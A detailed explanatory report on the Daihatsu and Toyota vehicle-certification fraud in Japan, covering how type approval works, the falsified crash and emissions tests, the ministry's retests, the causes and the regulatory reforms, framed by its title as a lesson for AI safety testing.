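# The Daihatsu and Toyota certification fraud and what it implies for AI safety testing

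## How does Japan approve a new car, and what did Daihatsu falsify?

Daihatsu, a Japanese maker of small cars, has been wholly owned by Toyota since 2016. In 2023 it admitted that its staff had falsified tests that a new model must pass before it can go on sale. The oldest case dates from 1989. In 2024, Toyota, Honda, Mazda, Yamaha and Suzuki reported improper tests of their own to Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism (the ministry). The fraud is relevant to AI because rules for advanced AI models also rely on tests that developers run on their own products. In Japan, the ministry, not the carmaker, approves each new car model, but it bases its decision partly on evidence the carmaker supplies, and Daihatsu falsified some of that evidence.

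### Approving the model instead of each car

Every vehicle on Japan's public roads must meet legal safety standards, which cover brakes, crash protection and emissions. In principle the state checks each vehicle individually. That would be inefficient for identical mass-produced cars, so the law provides a shortcut called type designation (known elsewhere as type approval). The ministry's *自動車の型式指定に係る不正行為の防止に向けた検討会 とりまとめ* (2024), the report of a panel it convened on preventing approval fraud, explains how the system works.

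Before production starts, the state judges whether the model meets the safety standards and whether the maker can build every car to the same specification. The National Traffic Safety and Environment Laboratory (the testing laboratory), a public body, examines whether the model conforms, and the ministry grants the designation. The maker then inspects each finished car itself, and nobody has to present a new car for state inspection. The ministry continues to audit the maker's quality control, and it measures the exhaust of certain approved models, including diesel cars, on test tracks and ordinary roads. It can suspend a designation, or revoke one that the maker obtained dishonestly.

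Approval depends on tests of a small number of prototypes. A crash test destroys the prototype, so the car tested is never sold. The result is evidence about the cars on sale only if the prototype matches them and the recorded figures come from that crash.

*調査報告書* (2023), the full investigation report by the committee of three outside experts that Daihatsu appointed in May 2023, describes the company's side of the procedure in detail. Engineers first develop the car on trial vehicles, then build a certification prototype, which is supposed to represent the production model. The company files a statement with its application, and the authority uses it to decide which vehicle to test and under what detailed conditions. The model must pass all the tests, which fall into four groups: static, dynamic, crash, and emissions and fuel consumption.

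Some of these are witnessed tests, which the maker runs in front of an official examiner. Daihatsu sends the prototype to its technical centre in Shiga, fits any parts whose design has changed since the prototype was built, and normally holds a rehearsal under the same conditions. For a Japanese approval, the examiner comes from the testing laboratory. The examiner inspects the car, watches the test, and afterwards checks the car and the measurements. Daihatsu staff operate the equipment throughout.

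The rest are in-house tests, which the maker runs alone and reports in writing. Daihatsu's staff write up the measurements in an internal test report, then copy the figures into a test certificate, which states the test conditions and results for the authority. Daihatsu writes this certificate itself, whereas the certificate for a witnessed test goes out in the examiner's name. For many of the crash tests from 2013 on, the same department ran the test, wrote the internal report and filled in the certificate.

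Under the UN's 1958 Agreement, member countries apply common technical rules and accept each other's approvals, so a maker need not repeat the whole procedure for every market. The rules fix test conditions in great detail because a country that accepts a foreign approval is trusting another government's examination. A country may refuse a vehicle that does not conform, and the government that approved it must tell the others and make sure the maker fixes the fault. By the end of November 2024, Japan had adopted 106 of the agreement's 173 regulations, including all 43 for passenger cars, according to the ministry's panel. A maker can also choose which member government to ask for approval. The Daihatsu committee notes that Daihatsu obtained its UN approvals from Belgium.

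The United States instead uses self-certification for vehicle safety. The maker declares that a car meets the federal safety standards and puts it on sale without prior approval. The regulator tests a selection of cars afterwards and can order recalls. (The US Environmental Protection Agency does certify exhaust emissions in advance.) None of Daihatsu's falsification took place under self-certification, because all the countries where it sells cars use type approval.

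### What the committee counted

Daihatsu had already announced two sets of falsified tests before the committee began its work. One involved door trim on export models and became public in April 2023, after an insider reported it to an outside body. The other involved a side-impact test on two hybrids. The company then asked the committee to look for similar cases, defined as deliberate acts meant to get a car through an approval test, including acts by staff who expected the car to pass anyway but wanted to be certain.

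The committee's three members were a former president of the Tokyo District Court, a practising lawyer and a former head of vehicle safety at the ministry. They and a large staff of lawyers and accountants held 327 interviews with 147 people, reviewed 97,325 emails and other messages, and surveyed 3,696 employees, of whom 98.5 per cent replied. Much of the evidence came from Daihatsu's own comparison of the certificates for its current models with the underlying test records. The committee investigated the mismatches that looked intentional.

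It found 174 further cases in 25 categories of test, and sorted them into three kinds:

- 143 false entries in test certificates (82 per cent);
- 28 alterations to vehicles or test equipment (16 per cent);
- 3 manipulations of raw data (2 per cent).

The false entries varied widely in seriousness. In some cases, staff misread the rules and covered up a legal test. For example, they understated the amount of fuel in the tank when the true amount was allowed. In others, they entered the required tyre pressure of 260 kilopascals when the tyres had been at 250. There were also certificates for tests that nobody had run. For example, Daihatsu reported seat-belt test results for both rear seats after testing only one. The two largest groups of cases involved tests of pedestrian head and leg protection (38 cases) and headlamp levelling (33).

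The oldest case is from April 1989, when staff polished an engine's air passages so that it would reach its target output, which the factory would not do to the engines it sold. Cases become more frequent from 2014 and occur every year after that. The committee links the rise to increasingly short development schedules. But part of the rise probably reflects where people looked, as the committee concedes in a footnote. The comparison of documents covered only models in production or development in 2023, so it was bound to find recent cases.

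Published totals differ because they count different things. The 174 cases cover 64 models worldwide and, according to Toyota's *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities by Daihatsu in Certification Applications* (2023), three engines. They are in addition to the door-trim and hybrid cases that Daihatsu had already announced. The ministry's *ダイハツ工業（株）の型式指定申請における不正行為の報告について* (2023), issued on the day the committee reported, gives the total for Japan as 142 cases in 46 models, including the two hybrids. Of these, 82 cases were in 28 models then in production or development, and 60 were in 18 discontinued models.

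The two totals agree exactly, although the committee and the ministry separate current from discontinued models slightly differently. The committee lists 138 cases for vehicles built in Japan. Four more concern a small truck built overseas but sold in Japan under the Toyota, Daihatsu and Mazda names, which makes 142. The remaining 32 concern cars for production abroad. Neither the committee nor the ministry shows this calculation.

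These figures don't show how many cars were dangerous. A case is one deliberate act in one test, so a false value counts once even if five brands sell the same vehicle, and two false values in a single certificate count as two cases. The committee left it to Daihatsu to determine whether the cars met the safety standards, and the ministry later did its own inspections and retests.

The evidence is also stronger for some findings than for others. A false entry usually leaves a trace, because the certificate and the internal report disagree. But for many of the altered vehicles and all three manipulations of raw data, the committee found no test records that directly proved the act. It relied on testimony that it judged credible against the other evidence. In two emissions cases, the committee suspected that staff had fitted a fresh catalytic converter just before the test. It heard denials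 and concluded only that the act was highly likely. The committee could not legally compel anyone to talk, and it warned that other cases might exist.

### Four tests and what they stopped showing

**The notched door trim.** In the side-collision test, a trolley moving at about 50 kilometres an hour hits a car with a dummy inside. The rules limit the forces on the dummy, and they also say that interior parts must not come away in a way that leaves sharp points and clearly raises the risk of injury. The rule on interior parts gives no measurement, and the test staff were unsure what an examiner would accept, so they cut notches into the back of the plastic trim on the front doors to make it break without a sharp edge.

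They did this in seven tests between March 2022 and April 2023, for export models such as the Toyota Yaris Ativ. The test was meant to show how the trim in a customer's car breaks, but they tested panels they had weakened with notches, unlike the ones the factory made. By the end of March 2023, customers had bought 88,123 of the affected cars. These approvals were for foreign markets, so the case falls outside Japan's type designation, but the method would work wherever the maker prepares the test car.

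Three of the seven tests took place in front of an examiner. Before the last of them, the staff learned that somebody had reported the practice. They put ordinary trim back on for the examiner's inspection, then cut the notches before the test the next day.

In a road crash, a sensor detects the impact and an electronic control unit determines whether and when to fire the airbags. An approval test is supposed to test this whole sequence. In five in-house tests between 2014 and 2019, Daihatsu's staff used a timer to fire the airbags instead. The models included the Daihatsu Move and Cast, and a small truck built overseas.

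In the side-collision cases, the reason was that the control unit had not yet been developed when the test took place, according to *調査報告書（概要版）* (Kaiami, Nishina and Nakayama, 2023), the committee members' summary of their report. To save time and vehicles, Daihatsu was using one crash both to gather development data and to satisfy the authority. But the engineers needed crash data to set up the control unit, so a single early crash could not properly serve both purposes.

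The test could then show only whether the airbag protected the dummy when it inflated at a moment the engineers had chosen. It could not show whether the car would detect the crash and fire the airbag in time. The staff assumed that the finished unit would work, but the approval test existed to check that assumption. They may well have been right, and Toyota reported that later technical checks confirmed that the airbags protected occupants.

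**The missing side of the pole test.** In this test, a car moving sideways at about 32 kilometres an hour hits a pole 254 millimetres thick, to imitate a skid into a lamp post. The hybrid versions of the Daihatsu Rocky and the Toyota Raize had to be tested on both sides. The left, or passenger's, side was the harder case because a fuel pipe and high-voltage wiring run there, so an examiner would witness that test. Daihatsu would test the right side in-house.

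Daihatsu had two cars for these tests. In an in-house test in June 2021, staff mistakenly crashed the first car on the left side instead of the right. In July they crashed the second on the left, as planned, with the examiner watching. An employee realised that the right side had never been tested only when writing the certificate for it. With no spare car and no time, the employee submitted the June figures for the left side as the result for the right.

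The state therefore had a valid result for the passenger's side but none for the driver's. Daihatsu and Toyota sold 78,440 of these hybrids before Daihatsu compared the certificate with its internal report in 2023 and found that they did not match. According to the ministry's *ダイハツ工業（株）の衝突試験に係る型式指定申請における不正行為について* (2023), Daihatsu ran the missing test on 24 May 2023 and told the ministry two days later that the driver's side met the standard. The hybrids had been on sale for about eighteen months by the time of the test.

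The authority had sensibly sent its examiner to the July test of the left side, which was the more dangerous one. The examiner's presence meant that this crash took place, on the correct side and on the correct date. Daihatsu falsified the test of the other side, which the authority had left it to run alone. An examiner at that test would have seen that the wrong side was facing the pole.

On 5 November 1998, Daihatsu crashed a Hijet truck head-on with an examiner present. The truck had no airbags, so the dummy's head could hit parts of the cabin and cause abnormal spikes in the readings. The rules allowed testers to remove such spikes only in some circumstances, and the staff feared that a truck they believed was safe might fail on a technicality.

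Before the official test, the staff set up the measuring system so that they could replace the passenger dummy's head-acceleration data with data from a rehearsal. After the official crash they made the switch, printed the result and handed it to the examiner, who had just watched a different crash from the one the printout described. The staff had decided to swap the data whatever the outcome, so the examiner could not have learned from the printout whether the truck had passed or failed. Daihatsu sold that version of the truck from January 1999 to November 2011.

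An examiner who watches a truck hit a wall cannot see head acceleration. The examiner has to rely on sensors and software, and in this case the maker's staff controlled both. According to the committee, the other two manipulations of raw data also happened in witnessed tests. In 1994 staff adjusted a sensor's calibration so that it would read head injury 4 to 5 per cent too low, though the car would have passed without the adjustment. In May 1998 a small car for Europe did fail, because a dummy's chest was compressed by more than the permitted 42 millimetres. Staff changed the figure to 41.5 before they gave it to the examiner.

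During a witnessed engine test in 2016, an employee who was supposed to call out the values on a fluctuating display instead read them from a note hidden from the examiner. The note, prepared beforehand, listed the numbers needed to reach the target.

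## What did the ministry find when it inspected and retested for itself?

The ministry found more falsification than the makers had reported, but few cars that broke the safety standards. It began inspecting Daihatsu on 21 December 2023, the day after the Daihatsu committee reported, and finished on 9 January. According to the ministry's notice of 16 January 2024, the inspectors confirmed all 142 cases reported for Japan and found 14 more, bringing the total to 156, still in 46 models. In nine of the new cases staff had improperly altered the test vehicle, and in the other five they had used test equipment that differed from what the rules prescribe. The committee had missed these 14 cases, though it had warned that there might be others.

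On 16 January the ministry issued a correction order, a legal order to remedy the violations. Daihatsu had to report within a month how it would prevent a recurrence, then report its progress every quarter. On 26 January the ministry went further and revoked the type designations of the truck versions of the Daihatsu Gran Max, Toyota Town Ace and Mazda Bongo, which are one vehicle sold under three names.

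The ministry's legal ground for revoking the truck's approval was how Daihatsu had tested it. Staff had used a timer to fire the airbags in two kinds of frontal crash test, so the vehicles they crashed were built differently from the one in the application. The ministry did not have to show that the truck was unsafe, and it had not yet published a retest. Trucks built before the revocation kept their approval.

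### Which Daihatsu cars passed?

Daihatsu had stopped shipping all its current models on 20 December, and the ministry told it not to resume until officials had confirmed that the cars met the standards. The ministry and the testing laboratory then checked every model with a confirmed case except one still in development, which left 45 models and four engines. They cleared the first models on 19 January 2024 and the last of those in production on 19 April. In its final results, announced on 25 June, the ministry found that 42 models and all four engines met the standards and that the other three models, all trucks, did not.

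The trucks failed the standard for preventing fuel leaks in a rear collision. The standard is meant to prevent fires, and it also requires the battery to stay in place in such a collision. The ministry's list of results gives the battery as the reason for the failure, and the ministry did not report a leak. On 5 July Daihatsu recalled 22,616 trucks. The recall notice, the ministry's *Vehicle Safety/Pollution Recall Campaign in Japan* (2024), gives the cause as "insufficient validation during development".

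Daihatsu's own check had not found the battery fault. In December the company told the ministry that it had verified 141 of the 142 cases and was still investigating the last. Toyota added that TÜV Rheinland Japan, an outside testing company, had confirmed both the results and the way Daihatsu reached them. Daihatsu's *Regarding the publication of the verification results of standard conformity*, issued on the day of the ministry's final result, described the battery fault as separate from the irregularities. If so, Daihatsu may have been right about all 141 cases and still have missed a truck that did not comply with the law, because it was checking the tests it knew to be false.

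The remaining case concerned the Daihatsu Cast and its Toyota-badged twin, the Pixis Joy, one of the cars whose airbags staff had fired with a timer. The airbags passed Daihatsu's later check, but a side collision could make the power locks lock every door, which would slow a rescue. Daihatsu's recall filing of 24 January 2024 covers 322,740 cars built between August 2015 and June 2023, and the remedy was a new lock for the driver's door.

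The ministry counts both models among the 42 that passed, but a footnote to its list shows that they passed after the recall repair. So 40 of the 45 models met the standards as sold. The other five are two designs under five names. In both designs, a proper crash test revealed a fault in something other than the airbag timing that staff had faked.

The passes are harder to assess because the ministry published only a circle or a cross for each model, without measurements, so an outsider cannot tell whether a car passed easily or narrowly. Daihatsu describes the work as technical verification "including verification testing", so it is also unclear how many of the passes involved a new crash test, especially for long-discontinued cars.

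### The engines that exceeded the limits

Toyota Industries, a Toyota group company that makes forklifts and engines, had falsified emissions tests, and some of its engines exceeded the emissions limits. Its case also shows how a manufacturer can compromise a witnessed test without tampering with the test itself.

To get an industrial engine approved, the maker measures the exhaust of a fresh engine in front of an examiner. Exhaust gets dirtier as an engine ages, so the maker adds a correction, which it works out by running an engine on its own premises for a prescribed number of hours. The total must stay below the legal limit. If the correction is too low, an engine that should fail can pass even when the witnessed measurement is accurate.

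Toyota Industries' special investigation committee (2024) describes how this happened with a diesel forklift engine called the 1KD. Engineers projected from the first ageing run that after 8,000 hours the engine would emit more soot than their target allowed. A second run with an improved fuel injector had other problems. The launch date was close, so a manager calculated the correction from estimated data, as if the injector fault in the first run had not occurred. The company submitted the result to the US Environmental Protection Agency and later used the American data for its Japanese approval. When it repeated the ageing test after the fraud came out, soot exceeded the legal limit after 500 hours in one of the two test cycles.

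In late 2020, the American agency began to expose the fraud by asking about old ageing data. In Japan, the ministry revoked the approvals of five industrial engines, some in April 2023 and the rest in March 2024, according to the ministry's panel. Three of the engines exceeded the emission limits, and the ministry judged the fraud behind the other two especially serious. It also issued a correction order on 22 February 2024.

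### Asking 85 companies to examine themselves

After the fraud cases at Daihatsu and Toyota Industries, the ministry ordered 85 other holders of type designations, including parts makers, to search their own records for fraud. By the end of May 2024, five had admitted fraud involving a total of 38 models, six of which were still in production.

| Maker | Models | What the maker reported |
|---|---|---|
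| Honda | 22, all discontinued | False entries in test certificates, chiefly for noise tests |
| Toyota | 7, of which 3 in production | False data in pedestrian-protection tests; altered vehicles in crash tests |
| Mazda | 5, of which 2 in production | Rewritten engine-control software in power tests; altered vehicles in crash tests |
| Yamaha | 3, of which 1 in production | A noise test under improper conditions; false entries for horn tests |
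| Suzuki | 1, discontinued | A false entry in a brake-test certificate |

The number of models is a poor guide to how much cheating occurred. Mazda reviewed 2,403 tests and found irregularities in five, but AutoInformed, an industry news site, reports that those five covered 150,878 vehicles. Suzuki's single case was a van version of the Alto. According to Jiji Press' *スズキにも立ち入り検査 型式指定不正で3社目* (2024), staff had entered a shorter stopping distance than they measured.

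Inspectors visited Honda, Mazda, Yamaha and Suzuki in June and found nothing new. All 31 of their models met the standards, and on 28 June the ministry let Mazda and Yamaha resume shipments. It also told Honda, Mazda and Yamaha to report every six months on their preventive measures; Suzuki had already completed its own.

Toyota's report was less accurate. On 5 July the company announced that it had finished reviewing ten years of approvals for "all domestic models" and had found problems only in the seven models it had named in May. The ministry had been inspecting Toyota since 4 June. On 31 July it announced that it had found violations in seven more models, four of them in production, and that Toyota had misreported the facts about two of the original seven. It issued a correction order the same day. Bloomberg's *Toyota Hit With First Corrective Order for Skirting Safety Tests* (2024)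 quotes a ministry official who called the irregularities "extensive and intentional".

Toyota's July announcement referred to a review of "domestic models," which may explain part of the gap. Such a review could have missed six of the seven new models, because foreign authorities had approved them under the UN agreement. But the seventh, the Noah and Voxy minivan, had a Japanese approval, and Toyota had tested it in 2021, within the ten years. In that test, staff used a mock-up of the dashboard and display instead of the production parts.

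Some of the other new cases are hard to explain as confusion about the rules. For the Camry, staff tested a different steering wheel from the one selected, then replaced the photograph in the test report with one of the selected wheel. In a pedestrian test of the Lexus RX, they recorded a speed above the permitted range and changed it to one within the range. Toyota's statement of 31 July 2024 describes this change as rounding down at the second decimal place.

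The ministry confirmed that Toyota's original seven models and the Noah and Voxy met the standards. It asked the foreign authorities to check the other six. Toyota had to report quarterly on its reforms, and it filed its fourth report in September 2025.

The final count, on 9 August 2024, was 80 companies with no misconduct and five with some. The ministry's announcements describe follow-up inspections only at the five that had confessed, so the clean results for the other 80 come from the companies' own searches. Inspectors found more misconduct than the company had reported at two of the six carmakers they visited, counting Daihatsu. At a meeting in June, members of the ministry's panel were troubled that the old fraud had surfaced only because the ministry ordered companies to look for it.

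### Was a harsher test good enough?

Toyota did not deny breaking the rules, but at its press conference on 3 June 2024 the executive Shinji Miyamoto argued that several of the improper tests had been more severe than the law required. A carmaker may use development test data in a certification application if the test matches the prescribed one. In five of the six cases Toyota had found by then, staff had used data from development tests that did not match, and Miyamoto described the conditions in three of those five as harsher. In one, a dummy pedestrian's head struck the car at 65 degrees instead of 50.

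The best-known example is the rear-collision test of the Crown and the Sienta. The rules require a moving barrier of 1,100 kilograms, give or take 20, and Toyota used one of 1,800 kilograms. Kinetic energy is proportional to mass, so at the same speed the heavier barrier carries about 64 per cent more energy.

The car does not absorb all of that, because some of the energy goes into pushing it forward. If a barrier of mass *m* hits a stationary car of mass *M* that is free to roll, and the two move off together, the energy left to crush metal is

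½ × *mM*/(*m* + *M*) × *v*²

where *v* is the barrier's speed. For a car of 1,400 kilograms, a weight assumed here for illustration, the heavier barrier raises this figure by about 28 per cent. So Toyota's test was probably harsher in this respect, though by less than the weights suggest.

More had changed than that comparison assumes. Inspectors found that Toyota had also put dummies in both cars, contrary to the rules, and had rewritten the Sienta's test weight. Toyota had reported neither. The ministry also noted that 1,800 kilograms is close to the 1,814 in an American standard abolished in 2006, but that the shape of the barrier differs. The barrier's shape determines which parts of the car take the load.

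*Japanese Vehicle Makers Mired in Wide-Ranging Fraud Scandal*, an essay on Nippon.com, leaves open whether the heavier barrier makes for a better test. It objects that 1,100 kilograms is an internationally agreed figure, and that countries that accept Japanese approvals rely on it. A maker that believes in a heavier barrier can ask the UN forum that writes the rules to change the requirement to "1,100 kilograms or above". Until then, a regulator abroad cannot know which departures were harmless. Miyamoto conceded much of this when he said that Toyota should have rerun the test under the prescribed conditions in each such case.

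The defence also doesn't cover several cases. Staff fired the Crown's airbags with a timer, which made the test easier to pass. By the ministry's account, they did this because faulty wiring in the prototype might have stopped the airbags from going off. Toyota also tested the Yaris Cross with an old type of luggage block after the rules had changed.

In 2015 the Lexus RX engine fell short of its target power in testing, so staff adjusted the engine controls until it reached the target and submitted that result. Nobody could call this a harsher test, and Miyamoto said the case was "different in nature" from the other five. Toyota later traced the shortfall to a partly collapsed muffler on the test rig, so the engine may have been sound. But the staff did not know that when they adjusted the controls, and they hid a failure they had not explained.

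The retests support Toyota's claim that the seven cars were safe enough to pass, but they don't show that its substitute tests were good enough to replace the official ones. Daihatsu's staff had also been confident in their cars, and only proper testing revealed the problems with the door locks and the loose battery.

### Was anyone hurt?

Nobody has publicly linked an accident or injury to the falsified tests. Toyota and Daihatsu knew of no accidents resulting from the fraud when the Daihatsu committee reported, according to Manila Bulletin's *Toyota subsidiary to halt shipment of all models over rigged safety tests* (2023). The recall filing for the door locks lists no defect reports or accidents, and Daihatsu knew of no accidents involving the truck batteries. ABC News' *Japan's top automaker Toyota acknowledges more certification cheating and apologizes* reports that Toyota said its own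 misconduct had caused no safety problems.

All of these assurances come from the makers, and they are weaker than they sound because both Daihatsu faults matter only in particular kinds of crash. If a Cast's doors had locked in a side collision in 2018 and slowed a rescue, nobody at the scene would have had a reason to blame the lock's design.

Most of the Japanese cars met the standards when officials checked them. Commentators often compared the affair with Volkswagen's diesel scandal of 2015, but Ferdinand Dudenhöffer, a German car-industry analyst, rejected the comparison in DW's *Is Japan's car-testing scandal the new Dieselgate?* (2024). Volkswagen had programmed its engines to clean their exhaust only during laboratory tests, and on the road they emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Toyota Industries' case is closer to Volkswagen's, because three of its engines exceeded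 the emission limits their approvals were supposed to guarantee.

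## Why did the cheating last so long, and what has Japan changed?

Daihatsu's schedules left its test staff no time for failed tests, and nobody outside their department checked the reported results against the measurements. The Daihatsu committee described those involved as ordinary employees driven into a corner by circumstances. Japan has since required carmakers to police themselves more thoroughly, and the ministry supervises them somewhat more closely.

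### Schedules with no room for failure

The Daihatsu committee's account of the causes starts with the development schedule. After 2007, under a chairman who had come from Toyota, Daihatsu set out to earn more from very small cars by developing them faster and with less labour. The Mira e:S, on sale from September 2011, took much less time to develop than earlier models, and the company regarded it as a great success. Later projects had to be faster still. When Daihatsu became a wholly owned subsidiary of Toyota in 2016, it also took on more cars for Toyota's businesses abroad, and its strength within the group was fast development.

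Daihatsu scheduled development as if every stage would go well, and only top management could move a launch date. Styling decisions tended to run late, and design faults caused further delays. Certification came last, so these delays cut into the time left for it. Other departments expected every car to pass. Each crash test destroys a car, and Daihatsu limited the number of test cars to save money, so if a car failed, there might be no second one to test before the launch.

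The committee's survey let development and certification staff choose any number of 15 possible causes. Of the 3,613 who answered online, 80 per cent chose overly tight schedules, 70 per cent pressure to meet announced launch dates and 57 per cent a shortage of staff. Only 23 per cent chose a shortage of certification cars, and 10 per cent disregard for safety. The respondents were judging their own division, so they had some reason to blame the schedule rather than themselves, but 35 per cent also chose individuals' attitudes to compliance.

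The way Daihatsu managed its testers helps explain why they didn't ask for more time when schedules were tight. In 2011 the company merged the 15 departments of its technical division into two and cut many management posts. The remaining managers had too much to supervise and knew little about certification. One interviewee said managers invited staff to bring them problems, then answered "So?" and demanded to know why the work had failed and whether it would be finished in time. Several survey respondents said that anyone who called a deadline impossible had to write explanations on top of the work that was already late.

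Many of the staff also understood the rules poorly, and some had never been trained in them. Daihatsu staff used "official test" to mean a witnessed test, which made in-house tests sound unofficial even though they were just as much a part of the approval. The company also routinely reused development data in its applications, which made it harder to distinguish tests meant to improve a car from tests meant to prove to the state that it complies.

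### Were the executives to blame?

The committee found almost no managers who had ordered or condoned the fraud. With very few exceptions, no one above group leader, the head of a small team, was involved. The committee found no sign that the chairman, president or vice-president knew, but it concluded that the executives were primarily to blame and that the employees were victims of how the executives ran the company. It considered shortening development a legitimate business strategy, but faulted the executives for pursuing it without any precaution against the fraud it might lead to.

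The best evidence for this is a warning the executives received. After errors turned up in several approval applications in 2019 and 2020, staff from product planning and certification proposed building late design changes into the certification prototype, so that the car tested would match the car sold. At meetings in August 2020 and January 2021, which the three top executives attended, the staff explained that including every change would require a longer schedule. The company decided to include only changes to parts that affected performance, and added two weeks to the schedule. Later in 2021, staff made a mistake in the hybrid's pole test and had neither the time nor a spare car to repeat it.

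Nobody suspected fraud when the errors appeared, and the committee says only that a closer look might have revealed the missing checks. There were other signs in an annual survey that began in 2014, in which development staff complained that schedule and cost came before quality and that they did not have enough time to follow the set procedures. The results apparently went no higher than department heads.

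So the executives knew about the strain, though not about the fraud, and they controlled the time, staff and cars that the testers lacked. That is a good reason to hold them responsible, but it doesn't fully explain the fraud. Staff were polishing engines in 1989 and swapping crash data in 1998, long before the push to shorten development. Some later cases also had little to do with deadlines. In one example from the committee's summary, staff ran a pedestrian test of the Daihatsu Copen sports car slightly too fast. The car passed even though the higher speed made the test harder, but staff entered a false speed to avoid explaining the error to the authority.

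The finding that managers didn't know is also weaker for the older cases. The committee collected managers' emails and messages only for roughly the previous five years, so for anything earlier it relied heavily on what people remembered and chose to tell. The committee was also inconsistent about the main cause. In its chapter on causes, it calls the development division's culture the largest root cause, but in the next chapter it gives the executives' pursuit of speed as the root cause.

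### Why no check caught it

From 2013, one department handled many of the crash tests from the crash to the certificate, and nobody else compared its certificates with its internal reports. One employee told the committee that staff could have altered the raw data but nobody went that far, because a mismatch was unlikely to be discovered without such a comparison. This helps to explain why false entries in certificates far outnumbered manipulations of raw data. The committee warned that once somebody compares the documents to catch false entries, cheating staff may start to falsify the raw data as well.

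The comparison was not hard. Daihatsu announced the door-trim fraud on 28 April 2023, began checking its paperwork, and announced the pole-test fraud three weeks later, on 19 May.

Daihatsu had a certification office that should have sent faulty paperwork back. But the office belonged to the development division and saw its job as getting cars through, and its own staff often falsified certificates too. The company's auditors didn't make up for this:

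- From September 2021, the development division checked applications against parts data and drawings, but not against test reports.
- The quality assurance department did not audit the approval process as such. One of its teams reviewed development results, but only for emissions and fuel consumption.
- The internal audit department examined the approval process once, in the 2018 financial year. It read application documents, reviewed procedures and concluded that there was no room for fraud, because checks inside and outside the company already bound the process so tightly.

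Daihatsu's internal hotline received 1,968 submissions between January 2011 and June 2023. A few touched on the causes of the fraud, but none reported the fraud itself. The chairman, president and vice-president received a report of every submission each month, but the committee thinks employees didn't trust how the company would handle their reports. In 2022 only about 40 per cent of submissions led to an investigation, and in about 60 per cent of those the audit department asked the department concerned to investigate itself. People who reported anonymously never learned the outcome, even if they had left contact details. One survey respondent wrote that a report led either to a cover-up or to a hunt for the person who had made it.

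The insider who exposed the door-trim fraud went to an outside body instead of Daihatsu's hotline, and Daihatsu heard of it from that body. In its announcement, Daihatsu referred to an "internal report", which could easily give the impression that the hotline had worked.

A more independent hotline might not have been enough either. In the summer of 2023 the committee opened its own hotline, run by its outside investigators, and received five submissions from the whole company and its Japanese subsidiaries. That low number is weak evidence, because by then employees could also use the survey or speak in interviews. But some people talked when investigators came to them. One told the committee that admitting to past fraud for the first time had lifted a weight carried for years.

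### Three scandals, three reforms

The ministry had tightened the system three times in the previous decade, each time after a scandal. The ministry's panel gives the history.

| Scandal | What came to light | What the state changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mitsubishi, 2016 | Manipulated figures for running resistance, the drag that a fuel-economy test has to reproduce | The testing laboratory checks those figures; a ban on false entries, with penalties (2016); power to revoke dishonestly obtained approvals (2017) |
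| Nissan and Subaru, 2017 | Unqualified staff inspecting finished cars | Unannounced audits; detailed rules on final inspection (2018); correction orders (2019) |
| Hino, 2022 | Falsified fuel-economy and exhaust-durability tests, affecting all 14 of its current engines | Makers submit their durability data; auditors examine measurement records more closely |

Each reform dealt mainly with the part of the system that had just failed. Auditors began arriving unannounced, for example, because factories had been taking unqualified inspectors off the line on audit days. None of the three reforms made it routine to compare crash-test certificates with the records behind them. The reform after Hino came closest, because auditors began to read measurement records in detail, but at other makers they looked for problems like Hino's.

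The harsher penalties applied only to companies that got caught. Daihatsu's testers had little reason to expect that anyone would catch them, and they continued to falsify tests every year after the 2016 ban on false entries. The reforms did give the ministry the powers it used against Daihatsu and Toyota in 2024.

### What the ministry's panel decided

The panel met nine times in 2024 and concluded that the earlier reforms had focused on detecting and punishing fraud, while executives still didn't understand type designation or the risk of cheating. It found similar weaknesses at Toyota Industries, Daihatsu and Toyota. Management left approval work to the shop floor, product schedules allowed too little time for it, and nobody independent checked it.

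The panel also reported finding no case in which managers had led the fraud. That is hard to reconcile with the findings of Toyota Industries' own investigators, who described a manager calculating a false correction from estimated data. The panel may have counted only more senior people as managers.

The panel blamed poor management, so it wanted makers to build their own safeguards, and it proposed making three of them compulsory. Each maker would have to make legal compliance in its approval work part of company policy; name a director-level officer responsible for that work and a manager responsible for each model; and assess its internal controls and report on them.

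Most of the measures that directly address Daihatsu's failures are only recommended. They include separating development from certification, allowing schedules to change, keeping test records and protecting people who report misconduct. A manufacturer must include compliance in its policy, but it doesn't have to state that compliance comes before cost and schedule. The panel kept the list of compulsory measures short to avoid restricting how companies organise themselves.

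The ministry turned the main proposals into rules on 31 March 2025. According to the ministry's notice, they took effect in stages:

- **1 April 2025.** A maker that has received a correction order must prove, in its next application, that it has taken steps to prevent further fraud. If an offender applies to modify an approved model, the ministry can for a time demand documents that makers normally leave out.
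- **1 January 2026.** New examination fees reflect the cost of the anti-fraud measures and higher wages.
- **1 April 2026.** Applicants for vehicle approvals must describe their internal controls. After approval, makers must test production vehicles against the standards and report the results to the ministry.

The production-vehicle checks close a gap in the old system, under which Daihatsu could cut notches in the door trim of a prototype and nobody had to crash-test a factory-built car afterwards. But the maker runs the new checks too. The ministry still decides whether to approve a model, and it still relies on the maker for part of the evidence. In the panel's outline, the maker tests the car and submits the result, and the authorities investigate if the result looks doubtful, but a falsified pass may not look doubtful. The panel cites foreign precedents in which the authorities run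 checks themselves. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks the exhaust of cars picked at random, and authorities in EU countries check cars already in use.

The panel also proposed fewer audits and production-vehicle checks for makers with good internal controls. That would let officials concentrate on riskier companies and give makers a reason to improve. But a maker's rating would depend partly on its assessment of itself. In 2018, Daihatsu's auditors found no room for fraud, and under such a scheme that conclusion could have earned the company less scrutiny.

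### What Japan put off

An outside evaluation would make that rating more trustworthy. The panel wanted to make one compulsory eventually, but for now it is only recommended. The evaluators would need to be independent of the makers and know vehicle law, approval work and internal auditing. The panel expected that defining the requirements and finding suitable organizations would take time.

It also postponed two punishments. One was an administrative fine based on turnover or the number of cars sold, which could grow with the size of the offence. Japan's existing fines have fixed ceilings, while authorities in the EU and the United States can already impose penalties that rise with the number of vehicles. The panel argued that the makers had already suffered heavy losses and damage to their reputations, and that a fine does not make a car safe, so the state would still have to revoke approvals.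 This is a fair objection to replacing revocation with fines, but not to using both. A fine would also fall on the company whose executives set the schedules, and might persuade them to pay for more test cars and better checks.

The other was a ban on applying for new approvals. An offender could not launch new models and might have to stop selling existing ones whenever a new standard took effect. Innocent suppliers and dealers would lose business. The panel's concern was reasonable, but it means that larger carmakers are harder to ban.

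The panel said both punishments might become useful if makers offended repeatedly. Suzuki appeared in the ministry's inquiries in 2016, 2018 and 2024, though over a different kind of test each time.

### What the companies have done

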